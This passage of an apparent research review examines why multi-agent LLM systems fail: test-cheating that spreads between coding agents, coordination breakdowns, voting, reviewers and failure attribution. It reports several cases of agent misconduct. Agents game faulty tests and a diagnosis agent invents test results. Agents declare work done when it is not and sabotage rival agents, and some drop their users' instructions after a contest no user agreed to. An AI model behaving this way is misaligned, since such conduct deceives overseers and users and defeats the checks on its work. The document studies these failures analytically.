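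Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, and the code shows agents a method that works. The reviewer experiment suggests that agents can still learn the method from a rejected example.

Repeated examples had less effect than the contagion formula would predict:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
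| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

For Terra, one example cut the share of honest agents from 83% to 42%, so about half of the agents that would otherwise have been honest cheated. If each further example had the same independent effect, 89% would cheat after three examples, but the measured rate was 68%. Some agents or problems may be much less susceptible than others, in which case further examples mostly reach agents that would have cheated after the first.

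Warnings from honest teammates helped, especially if the system had not already accepted a cheat. After a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted. A similar note in the record made almost no difference, so where a correction appears matters as well as its content.

The handoff also affected whether cheating carried over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller, at 39% and 32%.

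Vaid then tested networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. No submission carried an "accepted" label, and one agent in each network was set to cheat. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

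It also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often such behaviour starts or spreads in ordinary work.

Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, false proofs spread through a team's shared library because the system automatically saved every proof its checker accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents using exploits that others had suggested on a message board. It cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have helped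 agents already misbehaving more than they persuaded honest ones.

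## Failures of coordination between agents

A pipeline can produce a wrong result even when each agent does its own part competently. Suppose a hospital's record agent accurately summarises a patient's knee surgery but leaves out that she can only come in the morning. The insurance agent correctly lists the clinics her plan covers. The booking agent reserves the earliest slot at one of them, which is at 3 p.m., and the confirmation agent reports the booking accurately. The patient can't attend, although no agent has written anything false. Agents can also make incompatible assumptions, repeat each other's work or leave the combined result unchecked.

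### What a handoff can leave out

A team can fail even when its members together have every fact they need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes three causes: the message format can't carry the necessary information, the sender picks the wrong facts, or the receiver misuses what it gets.

In their example of an unsuitable format, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these estimates reveals nothing, while exchanging the types settles the question. Chu and Shen measure the loss as

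Δ = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

Here Y is the answer, S is what all the agents know, P is their set of probability estimates, and U is the private information behind those estimates. H is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty. For the connectors, the estimates leave one bit of uncertainty and the types leave none.

In a longer version of the task, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer for 44 of 60 orders, while a model that read the underlying specifications got all 60 right. Similarly, a list of covered clinics from the hospital's insurance agent would be more useful than "probably covered" because the booking agent can compare the list with the free slots.

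Choosing the right facts to send is easier if the receiver can ask for them. In another test, one agent had a table of 16 or 64 entries, and the other knew which entry they needed. With messages limited to 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent as many entries as would fit, and all 100 when the second agent asked first. A Gemma model gained nothing from asking first, because it left the question out of 32 of its 50 requests.

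Sending more text doesn't guarantee that the receiver will use it correctly. One of the Qwen models received a compressed table of 1,024 entries in full and answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 correctly only when allowed more reasoning tokens.

The agents in the hospital's chain cannot ask each other questions, so the record agent has to guess what the booking agent will need. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends fixed message formats, which let a program check that each handoff is complete. A required field for the patient's available times would have caught the missing morning. But a format catches only the omissions its designer thought of, and weaker models may fail to follow it. *MASLab* (2025) traced 53% of one framework's failures on one test, and 57% on another, to badly formatted output when the framework ran on a 14-billion-parameter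 Qwen model from 2024.

### Duplicated work and incompatible designs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program and could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

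The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts, which occur when two sets of changes to the same code don't fit together, but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines but never discussed the parameter values their code should use.

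Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed traces to find the underlying causes. In 42%, an agent disregarded what its partner had clearly said it was doing. In 32%, an agent failed to keep a commitment or made one that its partner couldn't check. In the other 26%, communication broke down, for example when questions went unanswered. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it. Its partner had relied on the promise because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

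Pairs whose first message contained a plan had merge conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Easier tasks don't seem to explain the gap, since early planning made a significant difference at seven of eight difficulty levels.

On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature, some of this fall is expected because more features have to work. A 68.6% success rate for two features implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, so coordination itself probably became harder.

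### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in 2025. They used grounded theory, in which researchers read the material first and then build categories from what they find. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the original analysis covered more than 200 traces from seven frameworks, and lists the shares of failures in the table.

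| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
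| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Human experts labelled traces independently and refined the definitions where they disagreed. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model annotator to label far more traces than people could read.

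High agreement means the annotators applied the labels consistently, but a label doesn't always identify the cause. The hospital's missing morning could count as the record agent withholding information or as the booking agent failing to ask. The shares describe how failures divide among types, so they don't show how often a pipeline fails. Some of the modes, such as repeating steps, also affect single agents.

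The data are also old. They come from frameworks such as ChatDev and MetaGPT, in which developers fixed the agents' roles, and which ran mostly on models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. Losing conversation history is probably rarer now that context windows are much longer. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the agents in MAST's systems shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent has its own private context, some of MAST's failure modes don't arise, but failures that MAST doesn't list do, such as never discovering that another agent could have done the job.

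A taxonomy built from failed runs can't show which mistakes matter, because successful runs may contain them too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed debates with 500 successful ones and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successes. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group. Coordination errors appeared in 53% of failures and 14% of successes, and premature agreement in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. Failure to recover from a mistake appeared in 94% of failures and 37% of successes, but part of that gap follows from the definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered.

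On questions that combine facts from several documents, letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce the failure rate.

Agents may also ignore a check of the whole result. In a puzzle from *PARLEY* (2026), two agents had to make their grids match. The checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared the grids identical and blamed the tool.

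### Why the best components made a poor system

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested choosing the best model for each stage as a way to prevent failures. It used 2,400 real cases of acute abdominal pain with four possible causes, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. One agent ordered examinations and tests, another classified laboratory results as high, normal or low, and a third ranked the possible diagnoses. The study used 20 cases to develop the instructions, 1,190 to pick the best model for each stage and the other 1,190 to compare complete systems.

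GPT-4o performed best at ordering tests, GPT-4.1 at interpreting them and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis. Together, the three diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly. The best multi-agent system, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash for the first two stages and GPT-4o for diagnosis, reached 77.4%, and the best single agent reached 75.6%.

| Failure | Share of cases, best components | Share of cases, best multi-agent system |
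|---|---|---|
| Gathering agent stopped with too little information | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Diagnosis agent tried to order tests itself | 13.9% | 0.8% |
| Diagnosis agent invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The mismatch arose in the handoff from gathering to diagnosis. During selection, each model had done all three jobs, so Gemini reached its top diagnosis score of 78% using information it had ordered itself. In the combined system, it depended on information gathered by GPT-4o, which sometimes stopped before ordering an essential scan. The diagnosis agent had no permitted way to ask for more information, so it tried to order tests anyway and then made up the results. Allowing it to send requests back to the gathering agent might have prevented some of these errors.

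The way Bedi and colleagues chose the gathering agent probably contributed. They scored each model by dividing the share of guideline-recommended test types it covered by the number of tests it ordered, which favours models that order few tests. Across all the systems, this ratio had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). GPT-4o had the highest ratio, but it may not have been the most useful gatherer for the next agent.

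The 77.4% system was the best of 25 alternatives on the test cases, so its lead may be partly luck, but the combination of winners beat only two of those 25. The cases came from one medical centre and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact gap may not carry over to other systems. Scoring each stage only on inputs it will not receive in use is a risk with any model.

### Eighty agents and one repository

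In August 2026, Anthropic had teams of agents spend twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. To contribute, it opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, they merged a smaller share of pull requests, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and they left most unmerged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

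Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate while doing substantial work on shared files. Every team produced a bad game, so a high merge rate doesn't indicate a good product. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Agents running on the same model can also collide because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents shared a queue for computing jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second, and in one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

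Code that assigns each agent a unique name and a separate part of the job would prevent the simplest collisions. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, though it expects the results to depend on the agents' instructions and their model's tendency to cooperate. Collisions matter less when agents don't rely on each other's work, as in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities.

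### Facts that only one agent has

In a hidden-profile task, the facts known to every member favour the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members reveal the right one. Psychologists devised the task in 1985 to study human groups. According to *Consilience* (2026), a later meta-analysis found that groups spent much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and ran 400 discussions per model. The right option won a majority in about 85% of discussions with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Random voting would have given the right option a majority 31% of the time, so most groups using the other models gained little or nothing from discussion.

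*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which the relevant facts are divided among agents. Groups averaged 30.1% across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for single agents with full information. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% after ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the system made every agent disclose all its facts in the first message. In ordinary discussion, the agents failed to share facts that they could use once disclosed.

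Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy on three tasks to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% when the system gave every agent all the information. A short protocol worked better without requiring full disclosure, and GPT-4.1 groups using it reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. For pipelines that handle personal data, this protocol may be more suitable than full disclosure, which would give every agent every private fact.

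### Why more trust is not a general remedy

An agent with a unique fact helps the group only if the others believe it, but believing a lone source can be a mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

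Suppose one agent contradicts the rest, and the listener can't check who is right. It follows the lone report with probability t. If a share q of lone reports is true, the listener is right with probability

qt + (1 − q)(1 − t).

Placing more trust (t) in lone reports improves accuracy only if more than half of them are true (q > 0.5). In a hidden-profile task, the lone report is true (q = 1), so raising t from 0.3 to 0.7 raises accuracy from 30% to 70%. The same change lowers accuracy from 70% to 30% when the lone report is a lie (q = 0).

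Telling one agent to disagree can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model. When Li, Naito and Shirado told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%.

To do well in both situations, a listener needs a reason to trust some lone reports more than others. It can use the source's record, as the scouts' contradictions made possible, or evidence attached to the claim. Khatua and colleagues suggest that coding agents paste the relevant code into a message when they claim to have finished it. Similarly, the hospital's insurance agent could quote the policy clause when it reports that the plan pays for only one surgeon. Mythos 5 did well in both of Anthropic's experiments, so a model that judges individual reports better can partly avoid the trade-off.

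### What newer models have and have not improved

Among the Claude models Anthropic tested, newer ones were clearly better at merging their work and detecting lies. On hidden-profile tasks, only Mythos 5 did notably better than the others. Anthropic didn't compare models on how often agents make identical choices, so there is no evidence yet that newer models do this less often.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, found that more capable models lose less performance when working in pairs. They tested 11 models on 32 types of puzzle, giving each puzzle either whole to one agent or split between two copies of the same model. The weakest models lost about half their solo score in pairs, and even the strongest scored lower. Adding four instructions recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). The instructions were to state only facts traceable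 to a source, ask for missing facts, combine both views, and recompute the answer before accepting it.

On HiddenBench, by contrast, greater capability didn't reliably help, and GPT-5 models did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues told each agent that its partner had the other part of the puzzle, while HiddenBench's agents didn't know that anyone had different facts. Newer models may therefore have improved more at requesting information they know is missing than at noticing that something is missing.

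Agents with conflicting instructions have also improved but still cause problems. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent forcing the others out or with no settlement, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers dropped their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest.

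## Checking, voting and tracing faults

A developer can catch some errors by adding a reviewer, having several agents answer the same question and vote, or checking results with ordinary code. Each method adds cost even to runs that would have been right without it. Its value depends on how many wrong answers it catches and on what the pipeline does after rejecting one.

### What a reviewer is worth

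Suppose an agent's answer is right with probability p. A reviewer rejects a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones. The agent tries each rejected task once more, is right with probability q, and nobody reviews the second answer. The final accuracy is

p(1 − f) + [pf + (1 − p)d] · q.

The first term is the share of right answers that pass the review, and the expression in square brackets is the share of all answers that the reviewer rejects. If p = 0.8, d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, then out of 100 answers the reviewer rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 8 of the 80 right ones. If retries are as accurate as first attempts, 16 of the 20 retries are right, and accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. This requires 100 reviews and 20 retries, so if a review costs half as much as an answer, the total cost rises by 70%.

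If retries are as accurate as first attempts (q = p), the gain simplifies to p(1 − p)(d − f), so the reviewer lowers accuracy only if it rejects right answers more often than wrong ones. But retries are often less accurate, because many rejected tasks are hard. The table shows the final accuracy when first attempts are 80% accurate.

| Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Retries 80% accurate | Retries 60% accurate |
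|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| 30% | 20% | 81.6% | 77.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 76.8% | 69.6% |

In general, a reviewer helps only if the retries are right more often than the answers it rejected. Of the rejected answers, 40% were right for the first reviewer in the table and 73% for the second. An agent that always repeats its first answer only breaks even, so the developer pays for reviews and retries without improving accuracy.

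Even with unlimited retries, reviewing until an answer passes would bring accuracy to only 90%, because 8 of the 80 answers that the first reviewer accepts are wrong.

A given reviewer improves accuracy less when the agent is better. If the agent is right 99% of the time, the first reviewer would raise accuracy by half a percentage point, and 94% of the answers it rejected would be right. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report the same problem with a monitor that looks for failed runs in a model's internal activity. With a threshold that flags 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alerts would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be real if 1% failed. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should look at first.

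A reviewer also needs something to check the answer against, which the reviewers in the agent teams Xie and colleagues studied probably lacked. But Kim and colleagues found that a central orchestrator that verifies agents' work can limit the spread of errors.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs to be seen this week, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

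3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

If three agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time and costs three times as much as a single agent. If a common cause makes the agents all right or all wrong together in half of all cases, the majority is wrong 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 15.2% of the time.

Adding voters removes only the independent errors. Eleven independent agents would give a wrong majority 1.2% of the time. With the common cause, that rate would be 10.6%, and adding more voters could not bring it below 10%.

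In a pipeline, the common cause can be a wrong summary that every voter has read.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. It found more agreement between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, but also between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

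*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for Gemini models alone. In the voting example, the share of cases with a common cause equals the correlation between two agents' errors. At a correlation of 0.42, the majority of three agents that each err 20% of the time would be wrong 14.4% of the time.

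*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Part of this correlation would arise even if the models reasoned independently, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often all the models fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the pairwise correlations predicted. Voting or choosing among the models' answers cannot get those questions right.

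More often, at least one model has the right answer but the vote doesn't select it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares its results with those of *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, and *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested models on questions about images.

| Test | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
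|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Bioengineering, 5 or 7 most accurate models | 90.0% | 91.1% | – |
| Questions about images, 17 models | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

The loss on Colombian law may come partly from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. The bioengineering vote included only the most accurate models and still gained just 1.1 points. In the image test, five of the 17 models belonged to one family, and they sometimes made the same error and outvoted the best model's correct answer.

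Voting can help a developer who doesn't know which model is best, because a vote can beat a typical model. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), groups of three models beat the average of a 34-model panel but didn't consistently beat their own strongest member.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better when errors are rare and mostly random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model that doesn't reason before answering.

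1. MAKER gives each agent a single move to work out. The agent reads the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move.
2. The agent writes the next move and the positions that result from it.
3. MAKER discards the answer if it is too long (over 750 tokens) or in the wrong format.
4. It collects more answers to the same step until one leads every other by k votes, then passes the winning positions to the next step.

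If a valid answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers are identical, the right answer wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.8 and k = 3, the right answer wins 98.5% of the time. When p is below one half, voting makes the result worse. At p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

To complete all s steps with probability t, the system needs

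k = ⌈ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)⌉,

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. The expected cost is approximately

c · s · k / (v(2p − 1)).

Here c is the cost of one answer and v is the share of answers that pass the length and format checks. With p = 0.999, a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle requires k = 3 and about 3.15 million valid answers. With p = 0.9, the same chance requires k = 8 and about 10.5 million. Because k grows only with the logarithm of s, a task of a billion steps at p = 0.999 would need k = 4.

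Small steps keep voting affordable. If an agent produces m steps before each vote, all of them must be right for the vote to count, which multiplies the formula's denominator by p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, voting on blocks of 100 steps costs about 2.7 times as much per step as voting on single steps, and blocks of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much.

Discarding suspicious answers mainly reduced shared errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. These long answers were too rare to change the average much, but they often came from steps that repeatedly confused the model. When the researchers allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would explain. Even with the checks, one step took 18 rounds to settle.

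The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the procedure is known in advance, a few lines of text describe the whole state, and each step has one right answer that code can check exactly. The researchers could therefore measure p on a sample of steps and choose k before paying for the full run. Ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, so the result shows only that a system of language models can reliably follow a known procedure, and whether it can find one remains untested.

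Few steps in the hospital's pipeline are suited to voting. Many different summaries of a patient's record would be acceptable, so the agents' summaries rarely match word for word, and a vote can't restore a fact that every agent left out. Voting works better for extracting the follow-up date because the answers are short and easy to compare.

### Checks that don't depend on a model's opinion

Ordinary code can check many results without needing a model to judge them. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), agents do office work for a simulated online retailer. A program then checks every refund to the cent, along with cancellations, stock changes and required emails.

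Reading a transcript can be a poor substitute for checking the outcome directly. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge customer-service runs whose success depended on the final state of a database. Successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message. The model classified 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence in that verdict distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance.

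The hospital could use four kinds of mechanical check or safeguard:

| Method | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the result | Code confirms that the calendar contains exactly one booking and that it is in the morning | A requirement that nobody included in the test |
| Typed format | The deadline field accepts only a date | A plausible but wrong date |
| Source lookup | Code compares the knee named in the summary with the coded entry in the record | A mistake in the record itself |
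| Saved state | The pipeline restarts from the point just before the booking | An error that entered before that point |

Tests and lookups usually have a low f, because a well-written test seldom rejects a correct answer. In the reviewer example, lowering f from 10% to zero raises final accuracy from 88% to 89.6% and reduces retries from 20 to 12 per 100 answers. But a faulty test can do harm. In Vaid's experiments, agents tailored their code to pass one.

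A source lookup gives the reviewer independent information that it otherwise lacks. It works best when the source has a structured entry, because without one a model has to interpret the text again. The lookup needs access to the patient's record, but a small program can do it and return only "match" or "no match", so the record doesn't have to be passed to another agent.

Saved states reduce the number of model calls needed for a retry. If the hospital's confirmation agent fails, restarting from just before its turn repeats one model call instead of all eight. To avoid duplicate bookings, the saved state has to include the calendar and other outside systems as well as the agents' messages. Restoring a saved state can't undo an email that the patient has already read, so checks are most useful just before an irreversible action.

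### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a failure, a developer needs to know which step to fix, but the last visible mistake is often a consequence of an earlier one. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest.

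The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then gave the task to language models, mainly GPT-4o (2024), using three methods. The model either read the whole trace at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining trace seemed to contain the error. The best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the faulty step was right only 14.2% of the time.

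Finding the faulty step more often took many more tokens. On traces from a hand-designed system, reading the whole trace at once took about 17,000 tokens and identified the faulty agent in 57% of runs but the faulty step in only 4%. A combination of methods found the step in 12% of runs, using about 149,000 tokens per run. Even the weak methods correctly identified which agent failed most often across the whole set, so they can help a developer decide which agent to improve first.

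Newer methods first work out which steps used which earlier results. For example, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that had to count the films shared by two top-ten lists. A web agent retrieved the rankings at step 12, an assistant compared them at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. The retrieved table was correct, but the assistant had left out the film in tenth place and included the one below it. DeFA followed the links between the three steps and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

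*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating a failed action. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a graph of how the steps affect one another. The table shows the share of Who&When runs in which each method found the exact step at fault without being given the correct answer to the task.

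| Method | Model | Hand-designed system | Automatically generated systems | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | GPT-4o | 8.8% | 15.3% | about 13% |
| One step at a time | Claude Opus 5 | 25.9% | 42.4% | about 37% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% | about 45% |
| Influence graphs | Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 55.2% | about 47% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7% |

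A newer model alone nearly tripled the accuracy of the simple method. Liao and colleagues' method improved results just as clearly without a newer model. But even the best result misses the exact step where the fault occurred in almost half of all runs. Deng and colleagues identified the agent at fault in 72.3% of runs.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a larger dataset that *ReCast* (2026) describes. It contains 12,326 runs that originally succeeded but failed after one error was added to each. On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the faulty step 80.3% of the time. But GLM-5.2 found it 69.7% of the time when just given the whole trace, compared with 17.9% on the original dataset. An error inserted into a successful run therefore seems much easier to find than one that arose naturally.

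A method can sometimes score well without diagnosing anything. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step as the fault was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service runs. Most of those agents had given up, and the label marked where they stopped. When the researchers replayed 596 failures from one model, only 66 contained an action that had made success impossible. On Who&When, the best fixed-position rule scores only 12% on the hand-designed system and 16% on the generated ones, so the newer methods do more than exploit the position of the label.

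Attributing a failure to a single error can also mislead. In one dataset that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% of traces had more than one labelled error. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for groups of related errors. But a run with many errors may have few decisive ones. *CausalFlow* (2026) found that in many failed runs, only one to three steps determined the wrong outcome.

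### Testing a diagnosis by replay

A developer can test a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and rerunning the steps after it. Canale and Soulis restored their simulated retailer to its exact state before the chosen step, replaced one action and let the original agent continue from there five times. They then repeated the test with the agent's original action as a placebo. Their score is the difference between the two success rates.

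The placebo matters because agents often succeed on a second try. When runs were restarted from a random step with nothing changed, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, those successes would be attributed to the diagnosis.

In one study, 13 models were asked to diagnose 62 failures. The best score was 51.3 percentage points, from Grok 4.7, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Rewriting the email led to success in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. One model instead changed a correct refund, and all five continuations failed, while three of five succeeded with the original refund.

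Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise live runs, with one chance to replace an action before it became irreversible. The supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 runs that were going to fail, but in only 1 to 8 of the 25 that were going to succeed. By the standards of the reviewer formula, they were excellent at detecting failure, but their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points, because many came at the wrong moment or changed the wrong thing.

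GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs and 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. It often intervened early to make the agent look something up, but the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

All these runs used single agents, mostly small models, in a simulation that code could restore perfectly. A hospital would need a test copy of its booking system to do the same, and each fault diagnosis would take ten partial reruns.

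### Estimating risk along the chain

Diagnosis begins after someone has noticed a failure, but a risk estimate can help decide which finished runs to check. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes an estimate for each agent that combines signs of the agent's own uncertainty with how it responded to earlier messages.

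The method learns two effects for each handoff. One, δ₀, applies if the sender was right, and the other, δ₁, if the sender was wrong. With one sender, the receiver's estimated risk of error is

r = σ(b + (1 − r_s)δ₀ + r_sδ₁).

Here b is the score from the receiver's own output, r_s is the sender's estimated risk, and σ converts the total into a probability. The method works through the pipeline in order, so each agent's risk feeds into the next agent's estimate.

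Suppose the hospital's booking agent has a 20% risk judged by its own output, so b = −1.39. If δ₀ = −0.5 and δ₁ = 1.5, a sender with a 30% risk raises the booking agent's risk to 22%, and one with an 80% risk raises it to 43%. If the booking agent's message shows that it corrected the sender, δ₁ can be negative. An earlier method the researchers used for comparison assumes that a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's risk.

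AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On average, the method raised AUROC by about 0.05 over an estimate based only on the receiver's output, role and task. In chains, passing risk estimates through several agents raised AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655.

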